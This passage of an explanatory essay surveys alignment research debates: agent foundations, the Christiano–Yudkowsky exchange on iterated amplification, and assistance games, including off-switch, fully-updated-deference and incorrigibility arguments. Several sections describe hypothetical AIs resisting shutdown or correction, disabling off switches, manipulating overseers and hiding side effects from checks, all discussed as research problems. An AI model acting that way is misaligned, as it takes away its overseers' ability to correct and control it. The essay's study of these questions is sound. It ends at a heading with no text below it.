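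The field's boundaries are also unsettled. *agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* praises the mission of Dovetail, a group doing mathematical research on AI agents, and concludes from the same discussion that people do not agree on what agent foundations is. A running index of posts, *agent foundations*, includes a paper on sequence prediction that Vanessa Kosoy announced in April 2026 and a request, added in May 2026, for papers that give a general formal definition of "agency".

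Some theorists now start from the trained network instead. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is about how the training process shapes what a model does in new situations. Shah's worry about too many steps between theory and system applies much less here. In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from the institute's alignment team and Timaeus, an alignment theory startup, had founded a nonprofit called Sequent. The founders want techniques that give people more confidence in the safety of superintelligent AI, which is close to what MIRI wanted in 2014.

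There is also a little evidence on whether the old theories fit the new systems. Dewey had allowed that a neural network learning to predict its inputs might count as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal learner, but he suspected that this description would be useless in practice. Cole Wyeth, replying to Altair's critics, said he had predicted that language models would, without extra training, do reasonably well on sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution, and apparently they do. He also cited work by Peter Bloem in which first training a model on a similar artificial task made it better at predicting text. Wyeth called the connection very loose, and nobody has yet met Dewey's test of using it to find or fix a safety problem. Still, these results count against the idea that such theories are irrelevant to trained networks.

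In a comment on Altair's essay, Ngo wrote that he now basically endorses something very close to the realism about rationality he used to criticise, and that he thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

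## The Christiano–Yudkowsky dispute over amplification

Although Christiano saw some promise in MIRI's work, he did not think agent foundations was the best way to make AI safe. He preferred to look for ways to align the kind of machine learning systems that companies were already building. Amplification is his best-known proposal for this, and Yudkowsky thought it could not work. In 2018 they published a long exchange in which Christiano answered Yudkowsky's objections and each described what might change his mind. The exchange makes it easier than usual to see whether they had different goals or different beliefs.

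### How amplification works

Training by reward can produce an AI more capable than people, but carries the usual risk that the AI will pursue only an approximation of what they want. Training by imitation is safer, but doesn't make an AI much more capable than the person it copies. Amplification is an attempt to use imitation to build a far more capable AI.

Let H be a human overseer and A[0] an AI that imitates H. In each round, the amplification step is H's slow, expensive work with many copies of the latest AI, and the distillation step is the training of a new AI to match the result quickly and alone. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the proposal, puts this in one line:

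A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

In a 2016 example from Christiano, someone asks an AI whether table salt or sugar is more soluble in water, and the AI does not know. H asks one copy of the AI how to quantify solubility, and it answers that you measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water. H asks a second copy how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and a third how much sugar does (2 kilograms). H compares the two figures and answers that sugar is about six times as soluble. Developers then train the next AI to answer this and many similar questions in one step. In the next round, H can ask for such a comparison as a single easy sub-question while working on a harder question.

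If H consults three copies of the latest AI in every round and every distillation is perfect, A[1] does the work of 1 + 3 = 4 people, A[2] of 1 + 3 × 4 = 13, and A[n] of (3ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/2. After ten rounds, that is 88,573 people. But nobody has to assemble such a team, because each training example needs only one person and three copies.

Christiano compared this to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. It used a neural network to suggest moves, searched through many continuations to find better ones, and then trained the network to predict the search's choices. Yudkowsky objected that the rules of Go determine who has won, which keeps the program aimed at winning however strong it becomes. He thought a network that only learns to imitate the results of its own longer reasoning has no such outside check, and can improve only as far as more reasoning would take it. Christiano agreed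 that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers that way.

### Why alignment might survive each round

The argument for safety is by induction. If A[0] is aligned, and amplification and distillation both preserve alignment in every round, then every AI in the series is aligned. The method also assumes that some people could solve any problem a more intelligent system could solve, given enough time, enough memory and helpers about as able as themselves. If that is false, the AI might remain safe but would stop improving.

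Small failures could add up over many rounds of amplification. If each round independently had a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through fifty rounds would be about 61%. Christiano hoped that the AI would be corrigible, meaning that it tries to help its user and to keep the user in control. An AI with slightly wrong values has a reason to stop people from correcting those values, but an AI that is slightly wrong about how to be corrigible might still welcome correction, which would let later rounds repair earlier errors. Whether corrigibility can tolerate such errors is a factual question, and several participants in the debate considered it a crux.

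*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* objects that "preserving alignment" is not a well-defined idea, because an AI is aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't send messages or stop people from receiving them. Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] works on and P[n] the policies it can choose from. If A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], then A[n+1] will plausibly be aligned on T[n] using P[n] too. But people will give A[n+1] harder tasks and more options, so the induction requires it to be aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1], which is much harder to establish.

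This could go wrong if H asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then favours AIs that win H's approval quickly, and after a few more rounds they may be extremely good at manipulating H.

The critic also says it would have been very different if people had presented amplification as a way to boost human researchers moderately, stopping at, say, A[10] and using that system to solve the rest of the alignment problem. People usually presented it as a way to get an aligned AI at any level without first solving the hard problems of human values. A reader who was working with Ought, a non-profit that studied how people can split up thinking, replied that helping researchers with safety was one of the main ideas there. So the critic and some supporters may have disagreed less than it seemed, because they were judging amplification against different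 success criteria.

### Aligned parts and an aligned whole

Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) began as a summary of his objections, to which Christiano added replies. Yudkowsky warned that his objections might rest on a misunderstanding of the proposal. His general complaint was that Christiano could answer each objection separately, but the answers seemed to make other problems worse. He wanted one concrete version of the scheme in which all the answers were true at once.

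Yudkowsky started with a point he expected Christiano to accept, that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Yudkowsky took the example to show that a system can understand something its parts do not. If the people inside don't understand what the system is doing, their good intentions can't steer it. Christiano had described the amplified system as people who each work for a single day and pass messages along without seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

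Christiano answered that his argument did not rely on good parts making a good whole. He thought a system becomes unaligned because a process in it optimises for the wrong thing. His goal was to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing one, and repeat. A reader called it self-delusion to claim that he had removed the pressure towards misalignment. Christiano replied that he had only stated a goal, and listed several such pressures that still worried him. One was that ideas might spread among the people in the system because they are good at spreading, whether or not they are useful.

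### Inventing what nobody inside understands

Christiano had asked for an example of something his system could not do, and Yudkowsky proposed inventing Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains a neural network using information about how the slope of the error changes as the network's parameters change. For a network with a million parameters, the full table of these second derivatives (the Hessian) would have a trillion entries, and the method uses the information without writing the table out. Yudkowsky imagined agents that each start out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of the day, and then stop. He could not see how any number of them would invent the method unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a more intelligent program, in which case they would have no idea whether that program was aligned. He chose this example because, as far as he knew, no everyday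 metaphor explains the method well enough for someone to use it in a design.

Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people can split up thinking, and that the obvious way to find out was to try. He thought his system could do things that seemed to him even harder than this, but he was not sure what Yudkowsky would count as harder, so he wanted them to agree on that before running any experiment.

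In the comments, one sceptic doubted that people could split up a problem that takes a brilliant scientist a year. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The sceptic conceded that they probably could, but still thought that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not match one scientist with a week, even though together they would have nearly 10,000 times as long. The sceptic worried that ten minutes is too short for anyone to absorb what the others have learned, so the understanding would exist only in the system as a whole.

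Another participant argued that a scientist working on a hard problem remembers many things at once, such as places already searched and past judgements about where to go next, and that a successor could spend a week catching up. Christiano thought that a large group might hold this knowledge between them, with each person responsible for a different part of a theory, and asked for an example of knowledge that could not be divided this way. He acknowledged that some skills are hard to divide because they exist only in the habits of a trained brain, and said the system would have to relearn those from scratch.

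### X-and-only-X, and how good an imitation must be

In what Yudkowsky called the X-and-only-X problem, developers can test for X and train an AI to produce it, but they need something optimised for X and nothing else. For example, if an AI writes a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, developers can run it to check that it works, but checking that it does nothing else is much harder. Yudkowsky imagined a program that also used the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. He thought difficulties of this kind could plausibly add two years to the development of an aligned AI.

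Christiano's idea excited Yudkowsky because a perfect imitation of a decent person would give answers with exactly the properties of that person's answers, which would avoid the problem completely. But he thought imitation was harder than superior performance. It is easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one that plays so much like him that a scholar can't tell the difference. He therefore thought that an AI able to imitate a person perfectly would already be a superintelligence, and that someone would have to align it before using it to imitate anyone.

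Yudkowsky thought that whether an imperfect imitation was safe depended on how it was imperfect. He would trust the AI not to hide things in Rubik's Cube programs if people knew that it behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. But if they knew only that nobody could tell it from a human, they would have no protection against harms that people can't detect.

Christiano agreed with nearly all of this and said he had never planned to rely on perfect imitation. He had in mind two other methods, informed oversight and reliability. In informed oversight, an overseer smarter than the AI, with some access to its internal reasoning, looks for undesirable side effects. Reliability means finding the situations where an AI is most likely to behave badly, or proving or understanding why it won't. He expected both to be hard. Christiano wrote that he would be largely convinced his approach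 was doomed if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible.

They also pictured the gap in intelligence between the AI and its overseer differently. Yudkowsky imagined people trying to control something far more intelligent than themselves. Christiano had argued in 2017 that before anyone builds an AI with an IQ of 200, they can build an aligned one with an IQ of 199 and use it to help. That works only if capability rises gradually and the earlier AIs really are aligned.

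Yudkowsky also recalled an older plan for coping with untrustworthy imitators, and spent a good part of his critique on it. Developers would train a million different predictors of human behaviour, so that at least one would be honest, and remove the bad ones by testing them against real people whenever their predictions differed. He estimated that this would take about 14 million samples, each a full day of someone's thinking, or more than 38,000 years in total. But Christiano had mentioned the plan only as one of three possibilities, and had since become quite pessimistic about it and no longer expected to use it. He also thought it would need far fewer samples than Yudkowsky estimated.

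The million predictors would also have made the system about a million times slower. Yudkowsky said he could accept something more like a slowdown of 20 to 1. Christiano had a stricter success criterion for speed, and replied that even a slowdown of 10 to 1 would be "almost totally doomed".

### What each of them wanted

Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in amplification. Developers would have to be able to build AIs that could imitate people and amplified groups of people before other AIs ended the world. These imperfect imitations would have to preserve the goodness of the people they copied. Together they would have to be intelligent enough for a pivotal act, with the alignment of the whole resulting from the alignment of its parts. Finally, developers would need a way to trust the imitating AI. If that method relied on samples from real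 people, it should require only about a hundred trustworthy people, or else include a convincing way to organise millions of less trustworthy ones.

A pivotal act is a single action large enough to stop everyone else from destroying the world with unaligned AI. A participant in an earlier discussion described the aim as building the least powerful AI that could stabilise the situation, then using the extra time to work out what to do next. One of Yudkowsky's readers assumed that the AI would have to develop something like nanotechnology or a method for copying human brains into computers. On this account, an aligned AI can be slow and narrow as long as it succeeds at one enormous task.

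Christiano wanted methods that nearly everybody could use for nearly everything. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that he and MIRI disagreed about "what constitutes a win state". He thought MIRI wanted to resolve a list of future challenges, including what happens if an aligned AI builds a dangerous successor. He was content to leave that to the aligned AI, which would be smarter and better informed than people. He aimed to leave the next generation of intelligences in about as good a position as people are in now.

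Christiano and Yudkowsky had different success criteria, but this does not explain their disagreement about amplification. Yudkowsky's conditions are claims about what AIs or groups of people can do, and he denied several that Christiano's plan also needs, such as that imperfect imitations stay safe and that groups can solve hard problems. Christiano also expected that the two sides would agree about which AIs were aligned if they could see everything those AIs would do.

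Yudkowsky objected that amplification could not produce a powerful aligned AI unless someone already had an aligned superintelligence, and he doubted that a few more insights would change this. He did not reject the research for being unfinished. He wrote that it would be odd to expect anybody to have a workable alignment scheme already, and that he could not point to a MIRI paper that provided one. He also recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano answered that nobody claimed to have finished, and that the main question was which directions were most promising.

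Christiano called the disagreement "almost entirely technical". He was responding to Yudkowsky's fear that they might seem to disagree about politics, such as whether a government could run a project involving a million people, so his remark does not rule out that they had different goals. But their whole exchange supports his description, because each of them named facts about AI and about thinking when he said what would change his mind.

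### Matching other AIs or beating them

In 2017 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, tried to list the intuitions behind MIRI's agent foundations research and Christiano's approach. She found four that both sides shared, six behind agent foundations and eight behind Christiano's approach. The shared ones included that a highly intelligent AI could have a silly goal and that most such AIs would try to gain resources and deceive their operators. MIRI's researchers expected to find simple principles behind things that look messy, as they thought philosophers had done for free will. Christiano expected good reasoning to be messy, and took the success of deep learning as evidence for this. He also thought that almost every technical problem either has a manageable solution or is impossible to solve for a reason that people can find, so he wanted to look for both.

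Nearly everything on the list is a belief about AI or about how research makes progress. One item is closer to a goal, which is that alignment researchers should look for ways to turn any AI technique into an equally powerful aligned version. But the list gives a factual reason for this too. Alignment researchers are a small fraction of all AI researchers, so they are unlikely to invent better AI than everyone else and should use whatever the others invent. Taylor was fairly optimistic about this approach, but she saw that it might fail because finding one good AI is probably far easier than aligning every AI someone might build.

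In a comment on Taylor's list, Wei Dai wrote that Christiano was only trying to match unaligned AIs that used the same mainstream techniques, while MIRI was trying to beat them to prevent their intelligence from growing explosively. Dai was more pessimistic than either side. He thought an AI with complicated human values would take more resources to design, maintain and secure than one with a simple goal, so even matching unaligned AIs would be hard. He also pointed out that some people at MIRI might aim to beat unaligned AIs without being at all confident of success, because they expected disaster if aligned AIs merely matched them.

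The goal can depend on the forecast. Suppose that ten AI projects are equally capable, and that nine of them use an alignment method that puts them at no disadvantage. If capability rises gradually, the nine together have about 90% of the power and can probably restrain the tenth. But if the first project to pass some threshold can take control of everything, the tenth has a 10% chance of getting there first. Anyone who expects the second scenario has a reason to want one careful project to move early and stop the rest.

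The same forecasts help to explain how much slowdown each man would accept. If the method makes the nine careful projects ten times slower, together they do only 90% as much work as the careless one, so Christiano's standard makes sense in a world of gradual competition. A project that is far ahead and needs to complete only one task might survive a 20-to-1 slowdown. Yudkowsky rejected a million-to-one slowdown because he did not think any project could get that far ahead of the others. These standards are mostly derived goals, so if Christiano and Yudkowsky had agreed about how AI would develop, they might well have agreed about how much slowdown to accept.

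Pessimism about alignment also affects the choice. Christiano told AI Impacts that MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI that does one thing, partly because it thought the whole problem was harder. He saw at least a one-in-three chance that researchers could solve the problem on paper in advance, and he believed MIRI put that chance close to zero.

### Can people split up thinking?

In 2018 Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break up tasks like the one in Yudkowsky's challenge, an approach that became known as factored cognition. He expected good demonstrations within one or two years. The toy experiments in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) had not tested whether people could break up such tasks.

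From September to November 2018, Ought tested the idea on 103 programmers, who worked in a relay on mathematical programming problems. Each worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed the notes and code to someone new to the problem. They started 40 problems and solved four. One problem passed through 41 people without a solution, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes and having time only to read them. She made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that she could do without understanding the whole problem.

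These results are discouraging, but they are weak evidence. The programmers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Ought estimated that one person would need 20 to 90 minutes for each, so the programmers may not have had enough time for many of the problems. They were also new to this way of working, and they worked in sequence, whereas amplification splits a question into a tree of separate sub-questions. Ought concluded only that people new to relays were probably less efficient in one than alone. It then tested tree-shaped splitting in 2019.

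Two years after Christiano's forecast, someone asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. Christiano said he was happy with the progress on some easier physics questions, but that it was "much slower than I had hoped". He invited the questioner to check again in a year and to count a lack of progress as further evidence against him.

Critics, including John Wentworth, thought the problem was more fundamental than a lack of practice. Markets and production lines show that people can split up some kinds of work very well, but a general alignment method has to split up every part of every problem it meets, and it would fail if even one part could not be split. They also pointed out that real bureaucracies often drift away from their official purpose, and asked why a bureaucracy of imitated people would do better. One reply was that designers could write a careful set of rules once and give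 it to every copy of an AI, whereas a human organisation has to train each new employee. At least one critic accepted this but doubted that it was enough to make the whole proposal work.

A defender of the research conceded that a small group, without additional tricks, probably could not solve hard textbook exercises in a subject none of them had studied. The defender also doubted that Ought had ever expected them to. This makes the failures less damaging, but also makes the experiments a poorer test than Christiano had suggested in 2018.

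By 2026, teams of dozens of AI agents were dividing up large software projects and long mathematical proofs. Their work is good evidence for Christiano's view that a system can do a great deal of difficult work in pieces. But it does not quite meet Yudkowsky's challenge, in which the agents knew only arithmetic and had one day to learn, because each modern agent already knows calculus and much else.

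These teams provide much less evidence that alignment survives amplification. Developers don't usually build the agents through a chain of imitations that starts with a trusted person, so nobody is testing the induction. The most impressive results are also in areas where a computer can check the answer. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, much as the rules of Go determine a winner, but it can't show that an agent did nothing else while producing it. This is the X-and-only-X problem, and a team of agents could complete every task its developers set without bringing them closer to solving it.

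### What came of the exchange

The exchange made the disagreement easier to follow. Rohin Shah summarized it as four objections and replies, and was most worried about splitting up tasks and about imperfect imitation. Some of the confusion had arisen because the proposal kept changing. Alex Zhu wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) to clear up misunderstandings, after repeatedly being confused and asking Christiano for clarification many times. Christiano had no major disagreement with the FAQ, but Yudkowsky first responded that he did not want to argue at length until he knew whether Christiano endorsed it.

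In the discussion that followed, Christiano gave a rough estimate of more than a one-in-three chance that researchers could find an alignment method that keeps working as AI becomes more capable, without much extra effort each time. He took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that they could not. This is a disagreement about facts, but Christiano did not think it was the crux of the larger dispute. Even if he were completely convinced that Yudkowsky was right about it, he would still be far from accepting MIRI's public position, because he already thought that alignment might need a lot of continuing work.

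By 2019 Christiano felt MIRI had conceded a lot about how hard it would be to give an AI the right training goal. He also told AI Impacts that the two sides had made little progress on why MIRI thought aligning AI like today's would be so hard. One of their remaining disagreements was about breeding animals for intelligence. Christiano thought people could probably breed an animal slightly smarter than humans that was also docile and friendly, then get its help breeding the next one. MIRI's researchers expected the friendliness to break down as the animals became more intelligent, and neither side could find an argument that persuaded the other.

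## Assistance games and the dispute over learning human values

Amplification copies people, so nobody has to specify what people value. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted the AI to infer what people value and to act cautiously until it had done so. MIRI objected to this plan too, and Russell and Yudkowsky argued about it in a short written exchange in 2022.

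Russell blames much of the danger from AI on what he calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and a machine pursues it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) compares this to getting three wishes from a genie and needing the last one to undo the other two. Russell wants machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining unsure what those objectives are.

### A game with a hidden goal

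An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found two flaws in using it to align an AI. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning, and adopts the reward function it infers, will try to get coffee for itself. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than someone who stops to show it where they keep the spare coffee.

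The alternative is now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward,

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Its reward depends on the true θ from the start, so it has a reason to learn, and the person has a reason to teach.

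In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. The person knows this, but the robot starts out considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot expecting that behaviour would infer that θ is between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, she loses 0.04, but a robot that understands this as a sign that the two items have similar value makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 47.84 to 51. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if the robot were not there is not always the best way to teach it.

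### Why an uncertain AI lets people switch it off

An AI with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but it does not know U. It can act without consulting the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

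Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A person who knows U will allow the action if it is good and press the off switch if it is bad, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by leaving the switch enabled.

The general result is that

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

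where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The left side is the value of deferring to someone who knows U, and the right side is the value of the robot's best choice without her. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative. This is the familiar point that free information never makes a rational decision worse on average, and here the information is whether the person presses the switch.

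The argument therefore works only if the person's decisions depend on U. The robot gains nothing by waiting for lightning that might turn it off at random. A person can also make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. Acting at once also has a 0.4 chance of being a mistake, so in this example the robot should defer as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

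A robot that is certain of U will defer only to a person who never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives a similar result for a robot that estimates people's preferences from what they communicate. If the person is imperfectly rational, a robot that is certain of those preferences will disable the switch.

Designers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. In the simulations for *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. The robot in the game can also learn about U only from the person's decision, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that another source of information might give it a reason to disable the switch. Suppose the person is wrong one time in ten, which makes deferring worth 5, and the robot can discover U some other way at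 a loss of 0.5. If it disables the switch, discovers U and then decides alone, the result is worth 5.5 after that loss.

### Fully updated deference

MIRI's main objection is that an AI will defer only while it has something to learn from people. Suppose the robot in the example notices three independent hints that its action is good, each four times as likely if the action is good as if it is bad. The odds rise from 3 to 2 to 96 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. Acting at once is now worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9. If asking lowers the value of deferring by 0.2, perhaps because it interrupts the person's work, deferring is worth only 9.7 and the robot stops asking. In general, if the action is good with probability p ≥ 1/2, deferring is worth 10(1 − p) more than acting, before subtracting any loss from asking. This advantage shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain.

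This can be harmless. If the robot is right to be 99% sure, the person would also prefer not to be asked, since asking loses 0.2 and gains 0.1. But if such actions are good only 60% of the time, asking is worth 5.8 and acting is worth 2, and the robot acts anyway. People want an off switch mainly for situations like this, where the AI is confident and wrong.

MIRI's *Problem of fully updated deference* extends the argument. An intelligent AI can foresee that it will learn more later. If it expects that it will then serve its final goal better than people would, it has a reason to avoid shutdown while it is still uncertain, so that it can finish learning. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022; CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley). His imaginary AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite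 colour, but it isn't sure what the colour is. The designers tell it that it should let them switch it off, because they know the colour and it doesn't. The AI asks them for the colour, and once they tell it, it has no more reason to defer to them.

MIRI thinks designers could not secure an AI's deference by building it so that it never expects to finish learning. The AI would have reason to let people take over only if it believed that what they do tends to be good by the true standard. But if people's behaviour reflects that standard, the AI can learn it by watching them. If their behaviour is instead uninformative because it is fairly good by every standard the AI considers possible, the AI can probably find something even better by all of them. And if no observation could ever resolve its uncertainty, the AI would maximise the average of the remaining possibilities as though that average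 were a fixed goal.

MIRI thinks the AI would need to believe that its own conclusions will still be wrong after it has considered all the evidence, including the fact that people want to switch it off. The closest thing MIRI could find was Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which an excellent predictor tells you that you will die in whichever city you choose, so any choice you settle on looks like a mistake. MIRI offered this only as a lead for further research.

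### A sign error

MIRI also funded research on what happens if designers make a mistake in the AI's model of what people want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the AI values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the person tells it.

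The faulty AI causes the −50 damage in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the AI treats it as evidence about θ, and no value of θ would make the faulty AI stop.

Carey then had the designers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown. The person could order the safe action and press the button if the AI disobeyed, which gave an average of 0.9. But a faulty AI would avoid the situations in which the button works if it could. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working AI shut down. Compensating the AI for whatever it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button would leave it slightly better off.

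The off-switch theorems assume that the AI updates correctly from a correct model, but an off switch is most useful when that assumption is false. Carey therefore wanted a small shutdown module that was simple enough for people to verify, would work despite large errors elsewhere in the system, and gave the AI no incentive to remove it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, so the objection is to relying on uncertainty alone.

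### What behaviour does not reveal about values

Even an AI with no bugs needs some way to get from people's behaviour to their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone is not enough. Let π be everything a person would do in every situation. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The AI knows only that

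p(R) = π.

Any R can satisfy this equation, because for every reward function there is some planner that would produce π. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and be good at getting what she likes, hate coffee and consistently choose what she hates, or have no preferences and just behave that way. More observation can't rule out any of these explanations, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows what she would do in every situation.

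The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help here. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that treats any reward function as its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

and the reversed explanation is only slightly more complicated than the original, because it adds two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the reasonable one. For example, an AI could suppose that the person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and that the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. This part of the argument depends on a reasonable choice of the language in which to measure simplicity.

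The AI therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's values or rationality that no observation can supply. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when somebody is behaving irrationally. An assistance game includes such assumptions in its model of how a person with a given θ behaves. The theorem shows that designers have to put these assumptions into the model and can't rely on the AI to discover them, but it is not an objection to the game itself.

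### What "provably beneficial" promised

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell's short account of his approach, offers a weaker guarantee than his stated aim of "provably beneficial" AI suggests. Russell writes that a robot that solves an assistance game will leave people no worse off on average "under certain assumptions about the support and bias of the robot's prior". The prior is the set of probabilities that the robot starts with, and its support is the range of possible values that it doesn't rule out completely. He also says that a robot uncertain about people's preferences has no incentive to resist being switched off and will generally defer to human control. The theorems do not guarantee permanent deference, though readers could easily take his claim that way.

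In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell said that MIRI's argument misunderstood the proposal, because an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of exactly zero. Bayes' rule can raise a very small probability but not a zero one, so a broad enough prior should prevent the problem. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops learning before it is certain, when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering. He thought that under any prior people know how to write, the AI's average estimate at that point would be far from human values.

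Russell and Yudkowsky agreed about some of the mathematics. Russell wrote that if an AI can't resolve its uncertainty about the objective, it will behave as though it had one definite objective, the average of the possible ones. He thought this did not apply to assistance games because people keep providing evidence about the objective, but Yudkowsky thought the useful evidence would run out.

Russell also argued that the learned values need not be perfect. If the AI's final estimate was off by only 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve without help. That seems right when the error in the learned values is small. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a slightly wrong assumption about how much a person discounts the future, or about how actions change the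 world, can lead an AI to learn a very different reward function.

Alexander complained that asking an AI to learn values only moves the problem up a level, because somebody still has to write the rules for learning them. Russell answered that writing a program for square roots is real progress over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of those values, but he objected that the rule would not make the AI correctable. People would never need to stop an AI that had the right rule, and an AI that had the wrong one would not let them edit it.

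Alexander thought the crux of the dispute between Russell and Yudkowsky was whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. This is mostly a question of fact, but neither man gave the other much to test. Russell did not write down a prior that includes human values, and Yudkowsky did not prove that writing one is impossible.

Russell (2024), in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, still described the theory as unfinished. He asked for a mathematical problem that people would be happy for a machine to solve, however well it solved it, and he thought assistance games were such a problem "under certain assumptions". Researchers still had to understand how real people fall short of rationality, and how to stop machines from satisfying preferences by manipulating them. They also had no proof that many machines helping many people would not interfere with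 each other.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes two things people mean by an AI that learns what they want. In ambitious value learning, the AI learns people's preferences about the very long term, so that if humanity disappeared tomorrow, the AI could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. In narrow value learning, it learns what its user is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano had the impression that researchers worried about AI safety mostly meant the ambitious kind, while those with a more practical orientation mostly meant the narrow kind.

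Narrow value learning may not go far enough, because people will eventually want to use the long-term plans of very capable AIs, which could be much better than their own. Christiano replied that people's present goals already include staying in control of their AIs, acquiring resources and working out what they really want. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals and leave the harder questions to people. He expected narrow value learning to make even superintelligent AI easier to control, though he said nobody understood the connection very well.

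Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to any AI that has to learn what people want from their behaviour alone, but it defeats only the ambitious aim. An assistant that books appointments can't rule out from behaviour alone that its user always books the opposite of what she wants, but its designers can safely assume that she doesn't, and she will complain if it gets a booking wrong. Nobody can make equally safe assumptions about how many people there should be in the distant future, for example, and nobody could check the AI's answer. Yudkowsky's claim that the learned values would be far from human ones is also mainly about an AI that people trust with the future.

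Fully updated deference is hardly a problem for a calendar assistant, which should stop asking about things it is 99% sure of. But it is a serious objection to Christiano's more hopeful version, in which a superhuman AI aims to keep its user in control. If that AI has learned a subtly wrong idea of control, it has the same reason as any other AI to stop people from correcting it. Carey's objection applies to both aims, because a programmer can get a sign wrong in any reward function. The damage depends on how powerful the AI is and on whether the off switch works independently of what the AI has learned.

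### An assistant in Minecraft

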